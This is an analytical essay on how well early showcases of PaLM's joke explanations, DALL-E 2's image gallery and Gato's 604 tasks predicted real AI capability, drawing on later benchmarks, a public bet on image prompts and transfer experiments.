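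### Does the kind of joke matter?

Six jokes can't cover many kinds of humour. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) was a broader test that used 600 jokes, with 150 in each of four groups. One group had puns on a word with two meanings, and another had puns on words that sound alike. The other two had popular Reddit jokes that needed either common sense or knowledge of particular people and events. Eight models each explained every joke, and one of the researchers rated all 4,800 explanations from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness. An explanation counted as good if it scored at least 4 on both.

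No model was reliable across all four groups. Puns on a single word were the easiest, followed by puns on similar sounds, which are difficult for models that learn from spelling. The Reddit jokes were harder still. Loakman and colleagues' statistical analysis implies that the odds of a good explanation were about 40% lower for either kind of Reddit joke than for a sound-based pun. Results for the two Reddit groups were similar, so the need for topical knowledge seems to have mattered less on average than whether the joke was a pun.

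Model size made a bigger difference. The odds of a good explanation were about 5.5 times as high for the larger models as for the smaller ones. If a small model succeeded half the time, a large one would succeed about 85% of the time. One joke alluded to the "Tide Pod Challenge" of 2018, in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry detergent. The full-size GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama models all recognised the reference, and their smaller versions all missed it or misread the joke.

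Given these results, the PaLM showcase isn't open to the objection that Google picked easy wordplay. Only one of the six jokes is clearly a pun. The others depend mostly on working out what someone is like or wants, which is closer to the Reddit humour that later models had trouble with.

Another gap in the showcase was that every input was meant to be a joke, so readers could not tell from it whether PaLM would also explain the humour in a sentence that had none. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said of such models in 2025 that "if it can say why a joke's funny, it really does understand". Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) connected his remark to PaLM in *Who's Laughing Now?* and argued that a model is extremely unlikely to produce a coherent explanation by accident.

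That is a good argument when the explanation is right, but models also produce confident explanations when there is nothing to explain. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked ChatGPT why it was funny that a cookie went to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized". It said this was a pun on "categorized". It correctly explained 23 of 25 ordinary jokes, but all 25 were on the internet, so it might have learned the explanations too.

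The researchers then removed the wordplay from 19 of the jokes but kept the question-and-answer form and the silly subject. ChatGPT still classified somewhat under half of them as jokes. When the researchers also removed the silly subject, ChatGPT classified none of them as jokes.

Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, found a similar weakness in newer models. Replacing a pun's key word with a random one, such as "attention" with "ukulele", often misled them. The study also showed that even a systematic test can exaggerate an ability. The researchers scored models on F1, which combines the share of puns a model detects with the share of its detections that are correct. GPT-4o's best score was 93% on an older collection and 87% on a set built around 128 newly gathered puns. A much smaller model, trained on the older collection, fell from 92.5% to 64%. Many of the older puns follow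 templates such as "Old ... never die", which a model can learn to spot without understanding the joke.

Google's researchers wrote new jokes for their demonstration, which made it better designed in that respect than some of the later tests. If they had also added some non-jokes, fixed the whole list in advance and published every answer, it would have been a small but useful evaluation.

### Writing jokes

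In 2022, some people hoped that models that could explain jokes would soon be able to invent them, but the early evidence was discouraging. Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times and received 1,008 jokes. More than 90% repeated the same 25 jokes, and four jokes, about a scarecrow, a tomato, a math book and atoms, made up half the total. When the researchers asked for jokes on specific subjects, ChatGPT mostly fitted new words into familiar patterns and often lost the punchline.

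*A Confederacy of Models* (2023), a study of stories by people and 12 language models, found that humour was the hardest quality for the models. They averaged 3.4 for humour and the best scored 6.5, but these averages are rough because each model received only ten humour ratings. *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) found that models struggled to write humour but could beat paid online workers at editing it out of a text. The researchers suggested that because models are trained to produce probable words, they learn to make sensible substitutions rather than the improbable ones a joke needs.

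Much less is known about how well current models write jokes. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) described benchmarks for generating humour as sparse and less mature than those for recognising or explaining it. The 2025 studies of joke explanation are also out of date, and models of late 2026 probably make fewer errors than those studies found.

### Were the benchmark scores better evidence?

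PaLM's benchmark results came out on the same day as its joke explanations and included its failures, such as the 42% of GSM8K problems it got wrong.

The average score on 58 BIG-bench tasks was more informative about timelines than any single result. Narang and Chowdhery compared PaLM models of several sizes and found that each doubling in size raised the score by about the same amount. Earlier models had followed a similar pattern. The result therefore gave people who had expected bigger models to stop improving a good reason to shorten their timelines, but those who had already expected the trend to continue should have shortened theirs much less.

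PaLM's main improvement on GSM8K was that it needed much less special preparation than the system that held the previous record. Its score was only three percentage points higher.

Some of the scores were less meaningful than they looked. A version of PaLM with extra training on computer code repaired 82.1% of the broken programs in a test called DeepFix, compared with 71.7% for the previous best. But in that test a program counts as repaired if it compiles, meaning a computer can translate it into runnable form, even if it still does the wrong thing.

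Scores can also understate what a model can do. Later in 2022, researchers gave PaLM some of the hardest BIG-bench tasks again, with prompts that showed it how to write out its reasoning. Its results improved considerably without further training. On one task, it scored about 50%, no better than chance, until the prompt changed. A benchmark score measures a model's performance with one way of prompting, so a forecaster who treated PaLM's first scores as its limit would have underestimated it.

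Even so, the benchmark scores were the better basis for changing a timeline in April 2022. They showed how much PaLM had improved on earlier models and how improvement depended on size, which helps to estimate when a later model might reach a given level. The jokes couldn't do this without a success rate, or a score for earlier models on the same kind of task. They justified a narrower update by people who had thought that no current model could explain a new joke. Later tests supported that update, but it was too early to conclude from the jokes that models understood humour about as well as people. More than a year after PaLM's announcement, judges still preferred a person's explanation to GPT-4's about two times out of three.

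## What error rates lay behind DALL-E 2's galleries?

The most famous DALL-E 2 picture shows an astronaut riding a horse. The psychologist Gary Marcus recalled in *Horse rides astronaut* (2022) that MIT Technology Review called the picture "a milestone in AI's journey to make sense of the world". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tweeted 45 minutes after the DALL-E 2 announcement that AGI was going to be "wild".

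OpenAI probably didn't need much selection to make DALL-E 2's pictures look good. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), who studied the system's mistakes in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, remarked that randomly selected outputs "mostly look very good". It was much less clear how often the pictures matched their descriptions.

Matching an image to its prompt requires *compositionality*, the ability to work out the meaning of a phrase from its parts and their order. "An astronaut riding a horse" and "a horse riding an astronaut" contain the same words. A system that ignores the order will still usually draw the first correctly, because people ride horses in most pictures that contain both.

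OpenAI's nine gallery prompts were an easy test of compositionality. Most had a single main character, such as a dolphin in an astronaut suit or a shiba inu in a beret. The teddy bear had to be on a skateboard, but that is the obvious way to arrange the two. A system that ignored word order might have drawn all nine, so even a full count of OpenAI's attempts would have been weak evidence of how well DALL-E 2 handled compositionality.

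### The failures OpenAI reported

In the DALL-E 2 paper, Ramesh and colleagues reported that the system had more trouble than GLIDE, OpenAI's older model, with the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube". They suspected that the cause was the CLIP embedding, the list of numbers that the system's first stage passes to its second. An embedding might record that a picture contains red, blue and two cubes without recording which cube is red.

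The DALL-E 2 researchers converted existing pictures into embeddings and had the decoder redraw them without captions. It swapped the colours of two objects in some copies and got their relative sizes wrong in another. Misreading a caption could not have caused these errors. The researchers had also kept GLIDE's direct route for the caption as a second input to the decoder, hoping it would help attach properties to the right objects, but it helped little.

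This diagnosis was useful for forecasting because, if one component was losing the information, a different design might fix the problem fairly soon. There was some reason to expect this, since GLIDE didn't use these embeddings and had less trouble with the cubes.

Ramesh and colleagues also reported garbled lettering and a lack of detail in complex scenes, including one of Times Square. They blamed the missing detail on the decoder, which drew each picture at only 64 by 64 pixels before enlarging it. They illustrated all these weaknesses with sample pictures but didn't count how often they occurred.

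### Fourteen hard prompts

Marcus and colleagues counted the correct pictures in the small April 2022 test that included the elephant behind the tree. They wrote 14 prompts aimed at weaknesses they suspected and looked at ten pictures for each. Five prompts produced at least one picture that was right in every respect, but no prompt produced ten such pictures.

Their notes on the individual prompts suggest that between nine and eleven of the 140 pictures, or about 7%, seem to have been fully right. The notes leave some doubt about which prompt was the fifth success, and the researchers ran one prompt twice. About half of the good pictures came from a single prompt, for a couple in evening dress caught in the rain without umbrellas. The success rate is 36% if one good picture in ten is enough, but about 7% if each picture is judged separately.

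DALL-E 2 was good at some things the researchers had expected to be hard. It drew a maple tree in January without leaves and a kitchen stool from above when told to. If a caption named only two or three objects, all of them almost always appeared. Most errors were in how the objects related to each other and which properties belonged to which object. None of the pictures of an old man talking to his parents showed two people older than him.

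Ten pictures per prompt is a small sample. The oil-painting version of the umbrella prompt gave five correct pictures, while another run, probably with the same caption, gave two.

The prompts were also unusually hard. Marcus and colleagues described them as much more challenging than the showcased ones, and dropped two ideas after checking on Google how easy such pictures were to find. So neither the 7% nor the gallery shows DALL-E 2's error rate in ordinary use. But the researchers published their full results, so readers can see what kind of prompt the 7% applies to.

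### Prompts with controls

Rassin and colleagues also chose prompts they expected to cause trouble, but they compared many of them with nearly identical prompts that shouldn't. They generated 12 images for each prompt. "A fish and a gold ingot" produced a golden fish every time, while "a fish and an ingot" never did. Without the second prompt, a reader might think DALL-E 2 drew most fish gold.

Across six such pairs, the unwanted property appeared in 97% of the pictures for the difficult prompts and 15% for the controls. In ten other pairs, an object in the prompt affected a different object. For example, "a zebra and a street" usually produced a street with a zebra crossing, but "a zebra and a gravel street" never did. In this group, the rates were 92.5% for the difficult prompts and 6.6% for the controls.

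The researchers also tried 17 prompts containing a word with two meanings, and both meanings appeared in about 80% of the pictures. Pictures of a bat flying over a baseball stadium, for instance, usually included a baseball bat too. These errors were easy to avoid, since replacing "bat" with "fruit bat" produced only the animal.

A much smaller model, DALL-E mini, didn't make these mistakes in preliminary tests. Rassin and colleagues suspected this was because it was worse at following prompts. A model that can only draw the most common meaning of "bat" will never mistakenly draw both meanings. A low error rate on a narrow test can therefore be a sign of a weaker system, which is a good reason not to rank models by one kind of failure.

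### Seventy-five random prompts

Conwell and Ullman ran the best early test, because they chose most of their prompts at random. The psychologists took 15 relations, including "in", "under", "pushing" and "helping", from research on how people see and think. For each relation, they made five prompts by drawing random pairs from 12 objects and figures, with a few restrictions to avoid prompts such as a box kicking something. When OpenAI's filter rejected a prompt such as "a man kicking a man", they drew a replacement at random.

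An average of 23 people judged each picture. The overall figure of 22% had a margin of error of about four percentage points. Relations between objects scored lower (16.9%) than actions by people, animals or robots (28.4%), which is surprising because "on" seems simpler than "helping". Conwell and Ullman suggested that viewers may be generous with vague actions, since a robot touching another could be helping it.

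The highest-scoring relation was "touching", which averaged 42%. Scores for this relation varied widely by prompt, with 87% for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana".

The spread is more informative than the average because it helps to explain the failures. Suppose one system represents touching correctly but often makes drawing errors, so it succeeds 42% of the time with any two things. Another system doesn't represent touching at all, but has learned from thousands of photographs what a child with a bowl looks like. Both could average 42% on the same prompts. A user of the first system could get any pair by trying a few times, and better drawing would make it reliable. Retrying wouldn't help a user of the second system who wanted an unfamiliar pair, and that system's average would depend on how many familiar pairs the testers happened to choose.

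Conwell and Ullman concluded that DALL-E 2 looks more like the memorising system. They added that it easily produced "a spoon in a cup" but not "a cup on a spoon". These two prompts were an illustration outside the main count, so they deserve less weight than the 75 prompts.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI hadn't published the training pictures, so nobody outside the company could check how many showed children with bowls. A monkey and an iguana may also be harder to keep apart in a picture, because two animals can blend into each other in a way that a child and a bowl can't.

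Either way, because success rates varied so much between prompts, a gallery can mislead even if the company shows typical outputs. The teddy bear on the skateboard may well have been a prompt like the child and the bowl, on which DALL-E 2 nearly always succeeded. OpenAI's random samples would then accurately represent DALL-E 2's results on the bear prompt, but they wouldn't help predict its results on a prompt about an iguana.

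### The horse on the astronaut

In May 2022, Google announced Imagen, another text-to-image system, and said it had a deep understanding of language. Marcus pointed to four attempts at "a horse riding an astronaut", all of which failed, though the system could draw an astronaut riding a horse.

Some people replied that the system had learned common sense, since horses don't ride astronauts. But Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, found that Imagen could draw a horse riding an astronaut if the instructions were specific enough. Marcus argued that this ruled out the common-sense explanation, and that the fault had to lie in how the system connected words to images.

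That is a good argument about this prompt, but it's based on a few pictures from other people. Google hadn't given Marcus access, and he acknowledged that his analysis was "science from the tea leaves" rather than a proper experiment.

### Alexander's bet

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, whose blog had followed the Metaculus forecasts that spring, wrote that he expected such problems to disappear with "a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor disagreed. He thought DALL-E 2's failures showed that it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general AI.

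They bet $100 on the question, with a deadline of 1 June 2025. Under the terms given in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, an image model would get five prompts and ten tries at each. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of the ten pictures was "correct in every particular", and Alexander needed three successes to win. Gwern would settle any disagreement. Alexander could choose the model, and robots could stand in for people because some models refused to draw humans.

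The table shows the judges' final scores. Surge, a company that employs people to label data for AI developers, judged the pictures from September 2022 and January 2024. Alexander scored the others himself, and Gwern confirmed the last set.

| Scene | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, December 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, a raven on her shoulder, a key in its mouth | No | No | No | No | Yes |
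| Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: an astronaut in space with a lipstick-wearing fox in their arms | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: a farmer with a red basketball in a cathedral | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

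In his first count for September 2022, published in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander gave Imagen three successes (the cat, the llama and the basketball) and announced that he had won. Of the two other new models he had tried, Google's Parti got two prompts right and a third in its eleventh picture, one too late to count, while Stable Diffusion got none.

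Alexander's readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran Surge, asked his staff to grade the same pictures. The staff accepted only the cat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, the basketball was more orange than red, and the robot holding it didn't look much like a farmer. Alexander had accepted the farmer partly because it wore "a little hat", and because swapping the human for a robot had made the prompt harder. He withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

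The terms of the bet set the prompts, the number of tries and the pass mark in advance, which was enough to rule out Parti's eleventh picture, but they didn't define what counted as a bell or as red. The person who stood to win the money made those judgments, and he found three successes where people with nothing at stake found one. There is no reason to think he was dishonest, since he published the pictures and accepted the correction.

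The mistake also affected his view of AI progress. In September he had written that the result made him more certain that scale and normal progress could be enough to solve very difficult problems. On Surge's count, the score had risen from DALL-E 2's zero to one, which was much weaker evidence for that.

Users of a prediction market were also too optimistic, putting the chance that Chen would declare a win by the end of 2023 at 62%. When his team checked DALL-E 3 and Midjourney in January 2024, DALL-E 3 did better but was still one prompt short of a win.

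The late 2024 result remained disputed. One user claimed, without posting the pictures, that Imagen had passed in September. Another credited Imagen 3 with four successes in December. Alexander counted three, because he couldn't see any lipstick on the fox. Three would have been enough to win, but he couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet continue.

GPT-4o settled the bet by getting all five scenes right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and said he was willing to call the ball red given the picture's overall yellow tint. Surge had been stricter about the colour of Imagen's ball, but this time Alexander would have won even if the basketball scene hadn't counted.

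Getting all five right at the first attempt is much stronger evidence than the bet required. Alexander himself wrote that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which were "getting some of them right by coincidence". But five prompts is a small sample. A model that succeeded on 55% of such prompts would get all five right about one time in twenty.

Both men were partly wrong in 2022. Even for these five prompts, the problem took three years to solve rather than a few months, if we count only pictures that an independent judge accepted. But solving it didn't require general AI, unless GPT-4o already counts as general AI.

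### Did five prompts test compositionality?

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus accepted that Alexander had won, but objected that Alexander had gone from success on five prompts to the much larger claim that AI had mastered compositionality.

He gave two main reasons why this didn't follow. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in the training data, and a company can make extra training examples for any problem people are talking about. Also, a few outputs are rarely enough to show what kind of process produced them, because different processes can give the same answer.

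Marcus tried a new prompt with five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel.

The training-data objection is reasonable, but Marcus had no direct evidence that OpenAI had trained on the five prompts, and one of his own examples counts against it. GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held up a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it. That prompt was new and seems about as complicated as those in the bet, so memorising Alexander's prompts wouldn't have helped much with it.

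The stage prompt is harder than anything in the bet, since it has five characters, a fixed order and several abnormal bodies. GPT-4o's failure shows that it had limits, and Alexander acknowledged this too. He had asked it for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key, and it couldn't get everything right. But failure on a harder prompt doesn't show whether a model memorised the old prompts or can combine a few things but not many. Testing that requires new prompts of the same difficulty as the old ones.

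Marcus also selected his examples. He found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour, but didn't report how many prompts he tried. If GPT-4o had failed on one new prompt in ten, he could have found six failures in about 60 tries. He offered Alexander a new bet that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The bet would be a poor test of compositionality unless they agreed on an error rate, because a system could be right 95% of the time and still produce many counterexamples.

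### The same relations with DALL-E 3

Reversing the prompts is a better way to test whether a model can compose a scene or only reproduce familiar ones. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) first gave DALL-E 3 the 75 prompts that Conwell and Ullman had used with DALL-E 2, rewording 25 of them to get past content filters. They generated ten images for each prompt and, as in the earlier study, asked people which ones matched it.

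DALL-E 3 did better on every relation. For "on", "in" and "near", average agreement rose from below 40% to above 80%. This comparison is probably the clearest measurement of progress after the 2022 gallery, because it used mostly the same prompts and a similar judging method.

The researchers then swapped the two things in each of 30 prompts, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Agreement fell significantly. It fell most for "on", "in" and "chasing", where order changes the meaning, and hardly changed for "near" and "touching", where it doesn't. The average over all relations therefore understates the drop where order matters. Fu and colleagues used the picture style that worked better for reversed prompts, so their choice of style didn't make the test needlessly hard.

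They suspected that reversed scenes were rare in the training data. To check, they used a version of GPT-3 to estimate how probable each prompt was as text, and compared this with how well the pictures matched the prompts. The correlation was 0.09, which is statistically significant but means that a prompt's probability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well the pictures matched. The reversal itself is much better evidence for their explanation than this correlation.

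Prompts that combined two relations caused more trouble. The researchers wrote 60 of them, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder". Agreement was fairly high for a few combinations but low for most. Fu and colleagues thought the underlying difficulty might be keeping several objects apart, rather than understanding relations.

They also made sure that DALL-E 3 received their exact wording, because GPT-4 may otherwise rewrite a prompt before passing it on. Blocking the rewriting makes sense for studying the image model, but users had both models, and a good rewrite might have prevented some of the failures. The study therefore tested only one component of the product, and that component was older than GPT-4o, whose images won the bet later that year.

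### Image models in 2026

The original version of GenEval, a popular automatic test from 2023, is now too easy to be very useful. It checks simple requirements such as the number, colour and position of objects. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that scores rose from 0.61 when the test came out to about 0.90 for recent models.

Most of the remaining errors may also be grading mistakes. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making image models follow prompts better, rechecks 227 of its own pictures that GenEval had failed. The language model GPT-5.5 rated 190 of them (84%) correct. If the same share of failures were wrong for a model that scored 0.90, its real score would be about 0.98. But the check covered only failures, so it couldn't find pictures that GenEval had wrongly passed.

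Researchers replaced the test with the harder GenEval 2. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) reports that it has 800 prompts, 100 at each of eight levels of complexity. Two models that anyone can download are still far from perfect on it. *CAST* (2026) reports that FLUX.2-dev had an average score of at least 0.95 on 18.8% of the prompts, and Qwen-Image-2512 on 11.6%. The models didn't necessarily fail the rest, since a score of 0.9 would also be below that threshold.

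GenOlympiad, from October 2026, is an even harder test. Its 801 prompts include one for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131 and one for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. Under the strict rule, a picture passes only if it meets every difficult requirement. To check the number of dice, the grading program has an AI judge mark each die and then counts the marks, rather than asking the judge whether there are 23. On 117 hard questions that needed such marks, this method raised the judge's agreement with people from 68% to 91.5%.

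The best image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, passed 23.9%. OpenAI's four models, from oldest to newest, passed 5.2%, 6.0%, 10.2% and 14.9%. The oldest, GPT-Image-1, is the image generator OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, so the same generator got five out of five in Alexander's bet and about one in twenty here. Both results can be right, because Hu and colleagues deliberately collected prompts that are difficult for current models, and they warned that the scores don't represent performance on easy ones.

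The choice of prompts also affects which model looks best. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) notes that rankings on early test sets changed substantially with the category of prompt. In GenOlympiad, for example, Nano Banana 2 did better than GPT-Image-2 at physical consistency but worse at rendering text.

Strong and weak models may differ by more than their scores do. Hu and colleagues left out pictures in which the grader couldn't locate the objects, which happened more often with weaker models. Some of those pictures were probably bad, so leaving them out would have raised the weaker models' scores.

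Much of the remaining difficulty seems to be working out what to draw. GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9% to 33.0% when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first. The score rose from 6.5% to 55.8% on prompts that involve a hidden calculation, like the dice, but fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on prompts about space and perspective. Alexander had guessed in 2022 that a slightly better language model would solve most of DALL-E 2's problems. His guess looks right for calculation, but these results don't support it for spatial arrangement.

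GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5%, higher than any of the image models, by writing a program that draws the scene. Its pictures got a lower automatic aesthetic score than GPT-Image-2.5's. In 2022, DALL-E 2's pictures looked good but often didn't match the prompt. Four years later, the system that followed instructions best still didn't make the most attractive pictures.

### What the gallery got wrong about 2022, and what it got right about later

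The gallery made DALL-E 2 seem better at following descriptions than it was. Anyone who expected every short prompt to work as well as the nine pictures suggested would have been wrong most of the time on Conwell and Ullman's list. The gallery did fairly represent how good the pictures looked, and even the critics called them stunning.

The gallery was a better guide to what image models would soon be able to do than to DALL-E 2's normal performance. Three years later, a model could draw five awkward scenes on the first try. A forecaster who mistook the gallery for DALL-E 2's normal performance would have been wrong about 2022 but roughly right about how models would handle moderately complex scenes in 2025. The 22% figure was accurate for 2022, but anyone who took it as evidence that this kind of system would never get much further would have been badly wrong about the following years.

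No one could tell from the gallery's nine pictures, or from a single error rate, whether the remaining problems would take three months or thirty years to solve. People could see the pace of progress only by giving newer models the same prompts, as Alexander's judges did with the five scenes and Fu and colleagues did with the relations.

If Vitor had been right that drawing such scenes required general AI, GPT-4o's success would have meant that general AI had arrived. He more likely overestimated what the task required, in which case neither DALL-E 2's failures in 2022 nor the later successes were strong evidence about how close AGI was.

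## What did Gato's list of 604 tasks measure?

DeepMind published far more counts for Gato than OpenAI did for DALL-E 2. The main result in *A Generalist Agent* was that Gato got above half of the expert score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. This measured how well one network could imitate hundreds of specialists. The researchers separately tested whether the network could learn new tasks, but they used only a handful and got mixed results.

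### How Gato works

Gato takes in all its data as a single sequence of tokens, so each kind of data needs its own conversion. The software splits text into word fragments, each with its own number. Button presses are already whole numbers. A joint torque (how hard a motor twists a robot's joint) can take any value, so the software sorts it into one of 1,024 ranges and uses that range's number. Pictures enter as patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

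Gato has about 1.2 billion parameters. It is trained to predict only text and actions, not the next image or sensor reading, so it can learn what an expert would do next without learning what would happen as a result.

Most of the experts were programs that DeepMind had trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. DeepMind recorded what these programs did and generally kept only the runs that earned at least 80% of the expert score. Gato learned by imitating these recordings, without rewards of its own.

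Many tasks in the same family look alike, so Gato also needs a prompt that shows which one to do. In the tests, this prompt was part of a successful run of the same task.

### What "over 450 of 604" means

On DeepMind's scale, an agent that acts at random scores 0 and the expert scores 100. If random button presses earn 200 points in a game and the expert earns 10,200, Gato would need 5,200 points to score 50.

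A score of 50 could mean that Gato succeeded in half its runs, or that it got partway through the task in every run and never finished. For example, a simulated robot that earns a reward for each second it stays on its feet could score about 50 by always falling over halfway through.

The expert's skill relative to people also varies between tasks. In seven Atari games, it did worse than the average person, so an agent that matched it would still be below human level. In others, it was probably much better than people. Gato averaged only 30.9 across the 51 standard Atari games, yet it matched or beat the average person in 23 of them.

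All of the counted tasks were in Gato's training data, and every family of tasks averaged more than a thousand recorded runs per task. The test runs could start from new positions, but Gato had already learned from an expert doing the same task.

The number 604 is slightly puzzling, because DeepMind's list of control environments adds up to 596 tasks. The eight collections of text and captioned pictures used in training would bring the total to 604, but they have no expert to compare with. Leaving them out makes little difference, since 450 is about three quarters of both 596 and 604.

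More importantly, many of the tasks are closely related. DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments, supplied 254 of them. Most of its levels keep almost the same map from run to run and mainly change details such as the colour of the walls. Another 110 tasks came from four versions of the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies learn to balance or move.

### Results by type of task

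The table gives average scores for the larger groups.

| Group | Tasks | Average score (expert = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (following instructions on a grid) | 46 | 93.2 |
| DeepMind Lab | 254 | 91.4 |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 87.0 |
| Control Suite, from exact measurements | 30 | 63.6 |
| Modular RL (simulated bodies with different limbs missing) | 38 | 62.9 |
| Procgen (games with randomly generated levels) | 16 | 60.8 |
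| Additional Atari games | 28 | 57.8 |
| Standard Atari games | 51 | 30.9 |
| Control Suite, from images | 28 | 26.3 |

If nearly all the DeepMind Lab levels scored above 50, as their average suggests, they made up more than half of the 450. DeepMind published averages for 12 groups, including three small ones that aren't in the table. The overall average is about 76 if every task counts equally, but 65 if every group does.

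The two Control Suite rows use largely the same tasks. Gato did far worse when it had to work from images, even though the experts it was compared with also worked from images.

When Gato was given exact measurements, it scored above 80 on 18 of the 30 Control Suite tasks and at or below 50 on about nine, so few of its scores were near the average of 63.6. In Meta-World, it scored above 50 on 44 of the 45 tasks and above 80 on 35, but above 90 on only three.

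Gato did best on the BabyAI group of tasks, scoring above 80% on all but three levels. On the hardest level it scored 75%, while two earlier systems scored 77% and 90% after training on that level alone with a million demonstrations.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design only on Atari. It did better than the average person in 44 games, compared with Gato's 23. At Gato's size, sharing the network with hundreds of other tasks seems to have made it much worse at Atari. A larger Gato might close the gap, as the researchers suggested. They said they had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time.

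The hand-picked dialogues had no comparable scores, and the researchers acknowledged that Gato's replies were often "superficial or factually incorrect". The unselected picture captions included two for the same picture, one about a man biting a kite on a construction site and the other about a truck with a kite painted on it, so at least one was probably wrong.

### Did training on many tasks help with a new one?

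Readers in 2022 could look up how well Gato did on familiar tasks, but they knew much less about *transfer*, or how far training on some tasks helps with others. Adding tasks to the list should make a system better at tasks outside it if transfer is strong, but if it is weak, someone has to provide an expert for almost every new task.

Ideally, Gato would have been able to do an unfamiliar task after seeing a demonstration. In early tests in new environments, it did not do significantly better with a demonstration than without one. A single image could take up more than a hundred of the 1,024 tokens in Gato's context, so the context often had room for only a few moments of a demonstration.

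The researchers therefore tested an easier kind of transfer. They left four tasks out of the training data, then trained the network further on up to 1,000 demonstrations of each. To save computing power, they used a smaller version with 364 million parameters. They compared networks that had first trained on all the remaining data, only on the new task's own family, or only on text and images with networks that had no earlier training.

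Training on everything worked best for two of the tasks, swinging a pole upright on a cart and assembling parts with a simulated arm, though its lead over training on the same family was smaller for assembly. In a DeepMind Lab task about collecting apples in the right order, training on the same family was enough to come close to the maximum score. In Atari boxing, the network with no earlier training seemed to do best.

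In *Gato's Generalisation*, Oliver Sourbut concluded that closely related training makes learning a new task faster, while unrelated training makes no difference or does harm. The first two results are a little better for Gato than this conclusion suggests. But "everything" included other simulations of moving bodies, so the extra help may still have come from related tasks. Sourbut also wanted more than four held-out tasks, which seems reasonable, especially as only one was an Atari game.

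He also pointed out an oddity in the scoring. The researchers tested each network every 100 training steps, averaged neighbouring results, and reported the highest average. This is a mild form of *best of k* (reporting the best of several attempts) inside a systematic evaluation. It makes the scores somewhat too high, but it probably doesn't change which kind of training worked best, because all the networks were scored the same way.

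The robot arm provided the most striking example of transfer. All the robot recordings in Gato's original training showed a red block being stacked on a blue one. After further training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took less than three hours to collect, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts.

Gato's earlier training clearly helped, but this comparison can't show which part of it did, because Gato had already learned from about 400,000 recordings of block stacking. In a separate simulated test with unfamiliar block shapes, the researchers varied the earlier training. A network trained only on stacking did best overall, beating the one also trained on games, text and the rest of Gato's training data.

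Without further training, the full Gato roughly matched a specialist network at stacking unfamiliar shapes with the real arm. It succeeded 24.5% of the time on one set of shapes, compared with the specialist's 23%, and 66.5% on another, compared with 66%. There was little sign that Gato's generality was an advantage.

These results mattered a great deal to anyone who took the 604 tasks as a sign that Gato could easily learn another one, but little to the Metaculus forecaster who moved their estimate to 2026 because a laboratory had put language and games into one system.

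### "The Game is Over"

Nando de Freitas, who oversaw the Gato project, drew a much bigger conclusion two days after the announcement, tweeting, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He was answering an opinion piece that compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*.

The rest of his thread was more moderate than the slogan. He listed problems that researchers still had to solve, including efficiency, safety, memory and "innovative data", and said that solving "these scaling challenges" would deliver AGI. He meant that AGI would require more than a bigger Gato, but not a fundamentally different approach.

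The Gato results gave him some support. Of the three model sizes tested, the larger ones did better after the same amount of training, and in simulation they generally needed fewer demonstrations to adapt to new block shapes. *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the argument that people should ask whether Gato scales and whether its problems are easy to overcome, not whether it already beats every specialist.

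That is a reasonable way to judge a prototype, but three network sizes are few to extrapolate from. The main comparison used only tasks in the training data, so it could show that a larger network would copy experts better, but not that it would need fewer experts.

Marcus answered de Freitas in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, arguing that larger systems still made the kinds of errors that critics had described in 1988. He quoted Murray Shanahan, also of DeepMind, who saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scale alone would lead to human-level generalisation. Marcus later wrote that de Freitas never replied.

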